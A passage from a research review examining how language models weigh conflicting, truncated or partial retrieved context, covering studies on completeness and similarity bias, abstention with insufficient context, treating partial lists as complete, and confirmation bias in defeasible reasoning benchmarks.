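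The models may therefore have preferred the whole passages because those passages repeated the answer at the end, rather than because they were complete. Models also favored Wan and colleagues' web paragraphs more often when an added sentence made the paragraph's position obvious. A better test would use a complete passage and a truncated one, each in two versions, only one of which repeats the answer.

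The experiment also varied only the generated passages. Tan and colleagues tried to vary the retrieved passages too, but couldn't separate completeness from other factors such as length. They conclude that cutting documents into passages puts retrieved text at a disadvantage, but they didn't show that completing a retrieved passage makes models follow it more often.

If completeness itself does have this effect, it is hard to justify in this setting, though a reader might sensibly distrust a text that breaks off because the missing part could contain a correction. The search system cuts every article at 100 words, true or false, so the cut is no evidence about a passage's accuracy. The retrieved passages also still contained the correct answer, and the models had already shown that they could find it.

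### Similarity to the question

The other factor Tan and colleagues identified is similarity, which they measured in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in context. On the TriviaQA questions where only the retrieved passage was right, the generated passages averaged 0.37 on Jaccard similarity and 0.90 on BERTScore, while the retrieved passages averaged 0.18 and 0.86.

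The researchers divided the questions into five equal groups by the size of this gap. Models generally favoured the generated passage more in groups with larger gaps. One question was which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The passage GPT-3.5 generated repeats the question's wording and names Karachi. According to the retrieved passage, the capital moved temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 1960s, and then to Islamabad. GPT-3.5 answered Karachi, although the correct answer is Rawalpindi.

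This result is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it, and so never changed similarity on its own. In the Pakistan example, the retrieved passage is also harder to use, because the reader has to connect "the early 60s" with the dates in the question. The models may favour text that is easy to extract an answer from, and such text tends to resemble the question.

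### Rewriting the retrieved passage

*Align Documents to Questions* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the conflict test with two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When the retrieved passage was right and the generated one wrong, the models answered correctly in only 14.2% to 19.4% of cases. The preference therefore persisted beyond the models of 2023, although both newer models are small and date from 2024.

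Li and colleagues then changed the retrieved documents, which Tan and colleagues had left unchanged. They built a rewriter that turns the documents into a passage that reads as if it were written for the question. The rewriter learns this style from examples about unrelated questions, so that it doesn't copy their facts. With rewritten passages, accuracy in the conflict test rose to between 65.8% and 77.4%.

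Rewriting had far less effect when there was no competing passage. It raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 42.6% to at most 44.6% on the ordinary Natural Questions test, but from 19.4% to 77.4% on the conflict test from the same dataset. The two tests use different selections of questions, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that presentation matters most when a model has to choose between passages.

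Completeness may not be the cause of the gain, because the rewriter removes irrelevant material, combines facts and addresses the question directly, as well as making the text read as a whole. The researchers also trained the lightweight version on rewrites they chose partly because those rewrites led a model to the correct answer. The retrieved documents didn't support between 9% and 14% of the facts in the rewritten passages, so the rewriting sometimes changed content as well as style.

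### Machine-written text and the effect of cutting

Models could also prefer generated passages because of their machine-written style. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had the models paraphrase human-written passages, which changed the style but kept the content, and then inserted either the correct answer or a false one.

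On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose a true human passage over its own false one 70.3% of the time, and its own true passage over a false human one 70.9% of the time. LLaMA-2-70B's figures were 81.4% and 81.0%. Whether a human or the model had written the passage therefore made almost no difference. The models' preference for true passages may have come partly from leftover clues, as with swapped names.

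The result changed when the models wrote passages from the question and its answer instead of paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages to human ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. LLaMA-2-70B showed no consistent preference, at 38% and 57%. This suggests that what matters is how directly a passage addresses the question, not whether a machine wrote it. The evidence is weak, though, because Chen and colleagues used only 100 passages and relied on the models' own reports of which passage they had used. Naphade's results suggest such reports are unreliable.

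In a similar test, neither model consistently preferred fuller passages of more than 300 words to those of normal length.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that search models can learn to prefer machine-written text when researchers train them to judge relevance. It also found that passage length affects the strength of this preference but doesn't fully explain it. This preference can affect which passages reach the answering model, and it could add to any bias in how that model uses them.

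*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment for developers deciding how to cut documents. The researchers gave four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters the same five Wikipedia pages per question, either in their original form or after one of thirteen transformations, including summaries, paraphrases, lists of facts and short extracts. For each transformation, they measured how often the page that held the answer still supported it.

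Whether the answer survived mattered far more than how the text looked. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 3.5 9B.

| Form of the pages | Length compared with the original | Answer survived | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Individual words deleted throughout | 47% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Short summary written for the question | 1.7% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
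| Extract chosen by word matching | 3.6% | 52.8% | 60.7% |

Deleting words left the text incoherent but lowered the model's score by only about two points. Extracts of whole sentences lowered it by more than twenty, because they often left out the answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B showed the same general pattern, but Mistral-Nemo did better with several of the shortened versions than with the original pages.

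These results don't necessarily contradict the idea that models favour complete text, because Ross and colleagues didn't include a passage written to support a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' models also had no trouble with incomplete passages until a competing passage was added. Both findings are consistent with a model that can use a fragment well but prefers a complete passage when the two disagree. Cutting documents badly can therefore remove the answer or make a model more likely to favour a more polished false passage over a correct one, though the evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

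### When models judge answers

Models also act as judges, comparing answers to a question and picking the better one. Developers use these judgments to evaluate and train other models. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Wu and Aji found that model judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

This resembles completeness bias, but judging an answer is a different task from weighing evidence. Users often want a thorough answer, but a passage's thoroughness matters only as evidence that the passage is true.

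A model's preference between the same passages can change with the task. For Natural Questions, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the quality of passages from 1 to 5. Its own false passages averaged 4.09, and true human-written ones averaged 4.00. When they asked how suitable each passage was for answering the question, the false passages averaged 3.00 and the true ones 3.27. On the same questions, LLaMA-2-70B rated its own false passages higher under both instructions.

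A judge's preference is easier to call a bias when one answer is objectively correct. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used questions with a correct answer, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A second model rewrote the wrong answer to exploit a suspected bias, such as a tendency to overvalue unusual information, while trying to keep the answer's conclusion the same. If the judge then made more mistakes, the researchers counted the bias as real. Across seven open models, these rewrites raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

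Lai and colleagues report that added length didn't cause the effect. But they counted a bias as real if errors increased at all, and rewriting a wrong answer to target one bias may also make it more convincing for unrelated reasons. Choosing a wrong answer in such a test because it looks comprehensive would clearly be a mistake, but it wouldn't show how the same model treats conflicting passages. A judge can often check a calculation or a program, whereas a model reading two accounts of a past event usually can't check which is right.

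## Do models treat partial context as if it were the whole?

In Tan and colleagues' truncation test, the model had to choose between two competing passages. A model can also go wrong with no competing passage, by answering a question its context leaves open. For example, given the earlier note that names only the director of *The Cardinal*, a model may name Ransohoff from memory or assume that Preminger was also the producer.

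Only the Preminger answer wrongly treats the note as complete. The Ransohoff answer shows that a model will answer without support from the text. Most tests of partial context count both as failures to abstain, so a high count doesn't establish that a model is biased towards treating partial context as complete.

### Sufficient and insufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a passage that names the wrong producer is still sufficient for a question about who the producer was. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, a text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't settle where Bob was born, but it would be sufficient if it added that all her children were born there.

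The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply this definition, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. Of the questions they sampled from Musique, a dataset whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context.

Models abstained less when they were given passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But these rates include questions that the passages did answer, where models should abstain less. The questions with insufficient context are better evidence, and models often answered those wrongly instead of abstaining.

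The models also gave the right answer to between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television comedy. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to recall the role from memory. Joren and colleagues count this use of memory as good behaviour, because their ideal model answers whenever the context and its own memory are enough together. Answering with insufficient context is not always a mistake, and it doesn't show that the model took the context to be complete.

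These models date from 2024, and the binary label does not distinguish a passage with half the answer from one on a different topic. Later studies examine partial context separately.

### Filling the gaps from memory

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored answers to each part of a three-part question separately. In one scenario, a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score is required and whether a 70% average is enough. The assistant's reference material may cover only one or two of these. The study paired each of five such scenarios with six selections of material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 resulting cases five times.

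With no guidance on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. The rates fell to 0% and 6% when Mohammadi added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover. However, Llama 3.1 8B also became too cautious on some questions, withholding an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

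The size of this drop suggests that both models could usually identify which parts the material covered. Before the instruction was added, they were told only that they were advisory assistants and that this was their reference material. An adviser who knows more than the reference material might reasonably use that knowledge. The scoring also counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true. These results therefore show that the models would answer from memory, not that they treated the material as complete.

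The remaining errors were subtler. When the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model asked whether using one was allowed answered with a flat "no". When the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. These answers turn a statement about many or most cases into one about all of them, which is closer to mistaking a part for the whole. How often this happens is uncertain, because the rate depended on which model judged the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added claim of this general kind in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 17% and 19% in the same responses.

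Changing the judge also removed Claude Haiku 4.5's lead over Llama. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but 2 points fewer when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the instruction still reduced the rate of unsupported claims, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

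The study is a pilot by one person, who wrote the cases and scoring rules and did the hand-labelling used to check the judges. On the final check of 30 parts, those labels matched the first judge's on 20 and the second's on 22. Both judges come from the same company as one of the models tested. The large effect of the instruction is probably real, but the study is too small to rank models.

### When the page gives only a broad answer

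Text can also be partial because it is too general. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is a specific inherited form of hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but the retrieved page, though accurate and relevant, mentions only hyperlipidaemia in general.

The researchers built multiple-choice questions from a medical database. Each question offered the right disease, four wrong ones and the option "Not enough information to tell". They asked each question with and without a page about the drug. A broad page mentioned only the family of diseases the answer belongs to, and a silent page mentioned neither the disease nor its family. The main analysis uses only questions whose wrong options were all close relatives of the right answer, so that the family name wouldn't help eliminate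 them. The table shows how adding each kind of page changed the results, in percentage points, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 2 7B and Granite 3.1 8B.

| Outcome | Broad page | Silent page |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | +14.7 | +28.5 |
| Answered correctly | −3.7 | −9.8 |
| Answered wrongly | −11.0 | −18.8 |

Models were more cautious with either kind of page than with no page, but the broad page had only about half the effect. More than half of the extra answers models gave with a broad page were wrong. The gap in abstention between the two kinds of page varied widely by model. It was 22.1 points for OLMo 2 and 18.2 for Granite, but only 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, which could easily be chance.

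On these questions, models gave fewer wrong answers with a broad page than with no page, but more than with a silent page, which contained less relevant information. A second test covered which species eat, hunt, infest or pollinate which others. In that test, a page that gave only the genus or family of the answer lowered abstention by 2.3 points compared with no page. Averaged over the three models, wrong answers rose by about 3.6 points and correct ones fell by about 1.4. Some relevant information was therefore worse than none, although most of the rise in wrong answers came from OLMo 2.

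For example, one of the species questions asks which plant species the American painted lady butterfly feeds on, and all five options belong to the genus *Antennaria*. The page mentions the genus but no particular species. That mention is equally likely whichever option is correct, so the likelihood ratio between any two options is 1, and the page gives an ideal observer no reason to prefer one. All three models abstained without the page. When given the page, Qwen2.5-7B still abstained, but OLMo 2 and Granite each picked a wrong species.

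Rayeed and colleagues conclude that a broad page makes a question look answerable. A page that doesn't mention the topic has the opposite effect, because it contains nothing that resembles an answer. But the models may also have been matching words. If a page mentions *Antennaria* and every option except "Not enough information to tell" contains that word, a model that favours options resembling the page will rarely choose to abstain, whether or not it takes the page to be complete.

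The researchers also edited pages that did name the answer, either replacing the answer with the name of its family or deleting every sentence that mentioned it. On 130 drug questions, models abstained 17.4 points less often when the page gave the family name than when the sentences were deleted. The researchers consider this proof that the family name causes the guessing. However, correct answers rose by 12.3 points and wrong ones by only 5.1, so much of the drop in abstention was useful. The version with the family name also kept the rest of each sentence, which may have contained other clues. At least 24 of the 130 questions included a wrong option that was not a close relative of the answer, and the family name could help to rule that option out.

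A further test removed the multiple-choice options. Given a broad page, no model named the exact disease, and between 17.5% and 45.0% of answers, depending on the model, named the disease family. "Hyperlipidaemia" is a correct but imprecise answer to what lovastatin treats, so the multiple-choice format of the main test probably caused some of the models' specific guesses.

*CLADE* is therefore good evidence that on-topic text makes some models more willing to guess, but weak evidence of a bias towards apparent completeness, because the experiment didn't vary how complete the page seemed. The models were also small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters, and came from older generations than Claude Haiku 4.5.

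### Finding lines that someone has removed

A model that could not detect missing text would have trouble recognising partial context. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model overlooks a missing line or lists one that is still there.

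A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6 and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. The code changes were hardest, with a top score of 40.0. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

The models were far better at finding added lines than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, three models scored about 99.5. When lines were missing from the poems, the same models scored 73.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 32.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 30.2 (GPT-4.1-mini). The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem even without the original to compare it with.

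Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text, because a deleted line leaves no position to draw on. To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. This fits their explanation, but a placeholder also shows where text is missing, which would help under almost any explanation.

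The models knew that lines might be missing and had the original for comparison, so these failures are neither guesses nor signs of a preference for complete text. Ordinary partial context comes without an original, and a model has to work out from the question what the text should contain. Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score on their test wouldn't prove that a model could do this.

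### When a missing name means "no"

Sometimes the absence of information does answer a question. A name missing from a guest list shows that the person wasn't invited, but only if the list is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction in *When Absence Is Evidence*. One of their examples asks whether any paper at a 2024 conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees the same titles each time, none of which contains the phrase, but the description of where they came from varies.

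| Source of the titles | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official index of the whole conference | No | The list is complete and covers every track. |
| Official index of the main track | Unknown | The list is complete, but the paper could be in another track. |
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown | The list is only part of what the conference published. |

Let S(q) be everything the question covers and S(E) everything the evidence is stated to cover. A name's absence from the evidence justifies answering "no" only if the evidence covers S(E) completely and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning the question covers nothing outside that range. A model that always abstains fails on the first row of the table, and one that always answers "no" fails on the other two.

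Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. Most of their material is 2,500 synthetic pairs. The two versions in each pair share the same question and facts and differ only in how they describe the source. In one pair, the titles come either from the "master index" of a conference's proceedings or from its "highlights digest".

The models could apply the rule when the text stated whether the list was complete. When the prompt explained the rule and let them reason in writing, they got both halves right in 94.9% to 100% of these pairs. They did much worse when they had to infer completeness from the type of source, usually treating partial sources as complete. Under the same prompt, they correctly answered "no" for 91.7% to 98.7% of sources such as the master index, but correctly answered "unknown" for only 6.7% to 22.1% of sources such as the highlights digest.

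Some of these labels are debatable. The partial sources also included an "activity feed" and an "update bulletin", and a reader might reasonably assume that an activity feed records everything. The researchers checked a sample of the items by hand, but they set the correct answers by design and report no results for human readers. Still, the models did little better on the highlights digest than on the other three partial sources.

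The researchers then used real documents. For 266 questions about the titles of papers in two official collections of conference proceedings, they prepared three matched lists:

- a complete list of the titles in both collections
- a narrower list, complete for one of the collections
- a partial list, with some of the titles from each

Each model answered under five prompting conditions. The first prompt gave no rule for when to answer "no", the second explained when "no" is justified, and the third gave that explanation and asked for written reasoning. The fourth had the model fill in a form about what the question asked and what the evidence covered, and the fifth asked for both the form and written reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of the conditions.

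| Model | Prompt | Complete list ("no") | Narrower list ("unknown") | Partial list ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

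Partial lists caused clearly more errors than narrower lists in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. The other three show no clear difference because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. When given the rule without reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every narrower and partial list, and Gemma answered "no" to all of them. Gemma also answered "no" to almost everything when it was not given the rule.

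A general habit of answering "no" explains those Gemma results but not its results with reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma did not answer "no" for 93.6% of the narrower lists, but it still did for nearly all the partial lists. It could abstain, and usually failed to only when the list was partial. This is the most direct evidence that models treat partial text as the whole.

The same comparison is evidence against the idea that signs of completeness attract models. The narrower list is complete for its own collection, so if the idea were right, the models should have mistaken it for a full answer more often than they did a partial list. They did so less often. They seem instead to treat a list as complete unless its wording conflicts with the question. A list from one collection visibly conflicts with a question about two, but a partial list from both matches the question, so the model has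 to notice the lack of any statement that the list is complete.

Results from drug labels fit this explanation. In another 267 sets of documents, the partial version was the summary at the top of a label, which warns that it doesn't include all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the three models correctly answered "unknown" for 85.0% to 100% of these summaries. Without the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 18.7% right despite the warning.

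Min and colleagues looked for the first mistake in each incorrect form that the models filled in for the synthetic questions. In 45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model, that mistake was in the description of what the evidence covered. The model had usually understood the question but misdescribed the source. The forms are the models' written accounts, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

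The difference between guessing and assuming completeness is clearest in Claude Haiku 4.5, which both Mohammadi and Min and colleagues tested. In Mohammadi's work, an instruction to use only the supplied material and point out gaps in it stopped the model from filling those gaps from memory. Min and colleagues told the model in every test to rely only on the evidence, and offered "unknown" as an answer. It still answered "no" to 40.8% of the synthetic questions that the evidence left open when given no further rule, and to 12.4% when given the rule and allowed to reason. An instruction not to go beyond the text can't prevent this error, because if a model treats a partial list as complete, "no" appears to follow from the text.

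## Do the biases persist across model families, sizes and reasoning modes?

Models are hard to compare on questions such as who produced *The Cardinal*, because each has different stored answers and different confidence in them. A model that keeps more of its answers than another may be more biased, or may just know more about films. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about objects with invented names, about which a model has no stored facts and has to work from the conversation.

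### A conclusion that gains support and then loses it

Their benchmark tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until new information overturns it. In the "default" version, a conversation opens with general rules and a few facts. Under the instructions, a rule holds for an object unless specific information about that object contradicts it. A program then adds one fact at a time and asks whether the information supports a hypothesis. The model must reply with only "yes", "no" or "unknown".

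This made-up example follows the benchmark's sentence patterns. The Zibber is a tool. Tools are generally blue, blue objects are generally heavy, and heavy objects generally hum. The hypothesis is that the Zibber hums.

| New information | Expected answer | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | None |
| The Zibber is blue. | Yes | Strengthens it |
| However, the Zibber is not heavy. | No | Weakens it |

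The first new fact confirms a link in the chain from "tool" to "hums", and the second breaks one. A program computes the expected answers by tracing the chain. The instructions say that specific facts override the rules, so a strong prior belief can't justify a failure to revise here, although it could in the earlier experiments.

Sadhu and colleagues measure confirmation bias with a bias gap:

bias gap = accuracy on updates that support the previous answer − accuracy on updates that defeat it

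The gap counts only updates that follow a "yes". In the example, a model that answers "yes", "yes", "no" gets both updates right. A model that answers "yes" three times gets the supporting update right and the defeating one wrong, and a model that always did this would have a gap of 1. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94, getting 97.0% of supporting updates and 3.5% of defeating ones right.

The benchmark also has an "inheritance" version, in which properties pass down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them, much as penguins are birds but don't inherit the ability to fly. The researchers tested nine models on 900 conversations across the two versions, and ran one model, Qwen3-32B, with and without extended thinking.

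| Model | Default: supporting updates right | Default: defeating updates right | Default gap | Inheritance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
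| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Almost every model handled supporting updates better than defeating ones, and Sadhu and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is nearly universal in default reasoning. The accuracy gaps are real, but they don't all have the same cause.

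### Wrong answers that are still revisions

In the example, the expected answer after the last update is "no", but "unknown" is at least as sensible because a light Zibber might hum for some other reason. A model that changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" has given up its conclusion, yet it scores no better than one that repeats "yes".

Sadhu and colleagues don't report how the wrong answers divided between "yes" and "unknown", but other figures in their appendices suggest that the two GPT models made different mistakes. For example, the anchoring rate in default reasoning was 43% for GPT-5.1 and only 2% for GPT-5-mini. This rate is how often the model's last answer was wrong and the same as its first, in cases where the correct answer changed between the start and end of a line of questions.

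All the models saw the same conversations, so a model that keeps saying "yes" for too long will have more updates that follow a "yes". GPT-5.1 had 2,552 supporting or defeating updates after a "yes". Gemma-4-31B, which was right on about nine in ten defeating updates, had 1,980, and GPT-5-mini had 1,848. GPT-5.1 therefore probably repeated "yes" in many cases where it should have stopped, while GPT-5-mini probably moved to "unknown".

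The instructions may explain why GPT-5-mini answered "unknown". In the inheritance version, they tell the model to answer "no" if something blocks the property and "unknown" if it can't determine the answer. The default version's instructions don't explain the difference. With the clearer instructions, GPT-5-mini was right on 99.7% of defeating updates. GPT-5.1's gap also shrank considerably, so unclear wording may account for part of it too. Sadhu and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation for the larger default gaps, which is that the updates in that version are more varied and include irrelevant facts and claims by sources of differing reliability.

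Llama-3.1-70B had 1,693 supporting or defeating updates after an "unknown" answer and only 951 after a "yes". Its low score on defeating updates may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "unknown" more than a tendency to stay with "yes".

The default version also included a question about whether each update strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of defeating updates as weakening, but gave the expected answer to the main question after only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can recognise what an update means and still fail to revise its answer. But if GPT-5-mini mostly answered "unknown" to the main question, its two answers were consistent, because an update can weaken a hypothesis without showing that it is false.

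Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar mismatch, labelling 85.1% of defeating updates as weakening but giving the expected answer after 14.9% of them. However, it also gave that label to 83.9% of the negative-sounding updates that changed nothing because the hypothesis had already failed, so it may have been responding to words such as "not" without working out their consequences. GPT-5-mini made that mistake only 7.1% of the time, so its labels are better evidence of understanding.

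### Reluctance to change, or a preference for "yes"

Even when a model does stick to "yes", the bias gap can't show that confirmation bias is the reason. A model would also have a gap of 1 if it ignored the update and repeated its last answer, or if it always said "yes". The bias gap leaves out the reverse case, where a model has said "no" and a new fact restores the hypothesis. Including it would help to separate these explanations, because a model that tends to keep its own answer should be slow to switch, while one that favours "yes" should switch easily.

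The model's earlier answers also stay visible in the conversation, so choice-supportive bias could produce the same result. Kumaran and colleagues could measure that bias because they hid the first answer in half of their trials, whereas Sadhu and colleagues always showed it.

They did test whether the order of the two questions mattered. Normally the model gave its answer before labelling the update. When they reversed the order for six models, the default gap changed as follows.

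| Model | Answer first | Label first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Every model that had a gap in the usual question order also had one in the other order, so the usual order doesn't explain the gap. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the only model with no gap in the usual order, had a clear gap in the other, so a score near zero in one format is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

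Reversing the order also made the labels less accurate. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 97.0% of defeating updates as weakening when it answered the main question first, and 26.4% when it labelled the update first. Much of the higher accuracy probably came from matching the label to the answer it had just given. The test didn't include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the models with the largest mismatch between label and answer.

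### Model size

Size had opposite effects in the two families from which Sadhu and colleagues tested more than one model. In default reasoning, the gap rose from 0.22 in the smaller Llama to 0.55 in the larger one, but fell from 0.60 in the smallest Gemma to less than 0.10 in the larger ones.

The rise in the Llama family is the less reliable of the two. Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" so rarely that its gap is based on only 413 updates, and the larger model's score includes an undetermined number of "unknown" answers. In the inheritance version, where the instructions were clearer, the larger Llama had the smaller gap (0.36 versus 0.48).

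The gap shrinks with model size more consistently in the Gemma family. This happens with either question order if we exclude Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 25 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion at a time. In inheritance reasoning, however, Gemma-4-12B had a smaller gap than Gemma-4-31B, so size alone is a poor predictor of how readily a model will revise a conclusion.

### Extended thinking

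The cleanest comparison in the study is between Qwen3-32B with and without extended thinking, a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, because the model's weights and the conversations are the same in both modes. Thinking raised the model's accuracy on defeating updates in default reasoning from 30.7% to 87.3% and reduced its anchoring rate from 48% to 3%. However, its accuracy on supporting updates fell from 97.6% to 88.1%, so thinking also made it give up a correct "yes" more often.

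Without thinking, the model had to reply with one word and had no room to work through the chain of rules, which has 10 to 20 links in the hard version of the default test. The large gap may therefore arise because a model that has to answer such a question immediately falls back on its previous answer. If so, thinking would remove that problem without changing how the model weighs evidence it has already understood. Chain-of-thought reasoning also doesn't always protect against an earlier belief, as Wan, Jia and Li found with Mistral-7B on common-sense questions.

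One model is also limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning. The only other reasoning model in the study was GPT-5-mini, whose default gap of 0.67 seems to contradict the Qwen result. If most of its errors were "unknown", as the other figures suggest, both results support the idea that reasoning makes it easier to abandon a defeated conclusion. The researchers didn't test either model with the question order reversed.

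### One passage on each side, with more models

*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger successor to the two-sided experiment by Xie and colleagues, which gave models one passage for the stored answer and one against it. It tested 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, replaced one item in each, and had Llama 3 write passages supporting the original and altered versions. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly from memory.

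As before, every model's memorization ratio was below 50% with only a contradicting passage and above 50% with a passage on each side. Su and colleagues also call this a strong confirmation bias, but an unbiased reasoner would again show the same rise, and here the stored answer was always correct.

Larger models kept the stored answer less often when they saw both passages. In the Llama 2 series, the ratio fell by 5.12% from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, and by a further 6.37% to the 70-billion one. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to conflicting information. If the larger models knew these facts at least as well, they were moving away from what Bayes' rule recommends, in the opposite direction from confirmation bias. Xie and colleagues didn't find this trend in their test on PopQA, where the smallest and largest Llama 2 models had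 the same ratio.

Some of the apparent susceptibility may not be a mistake. Only one of the three types of altered passage contains plain misinformation. Another describes a future change, such as Elon Musk heading Google in 2035, and the third describes someone else with the same name. These last two don't really contradict the stored fact, and the larger models were more likely to follow them than the misinformation.

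When the researchers added the year or a description of the person to the question, the ratio for Llama 3 70B fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. They suggest that models favor more specific text. But a question about 2035 makes the passage about 2035 the relevant one, so the model was mostly answering the question as asked.

The order of the passages also affected the models differently. When the contradicting passage came last, the memorization ratio was 56.44% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 38.97% for the largest. Su and colleagues randomised the order in their main test, so order doesn't explain the overall fall in the ratio with model size, but comparing models in a single order would exaggerate that fall.

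### Accuracy and even-handedness

Yang and colleagues, who found that seven models favoured earlier evidence, also examined whether more capable models use conflicting passages more evenly. They scored some questions on accuracy. For questions where all the passages were legitimate, they asked the models for a summary that included every passage. These questions involved different people with the same name, answers at different levels of detail, and opposing viewpoints.

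They measured how evenly a summary used its sources by giving a small language model every possible combination of the passages and recording how much each passage raised the probability the model assigned to the summary. They turned these contributions into a score from 0, when all passages contribute equally, to 100, when only one contributes. The accuracy column below is for questions that require reasoning across several conflicting statements.

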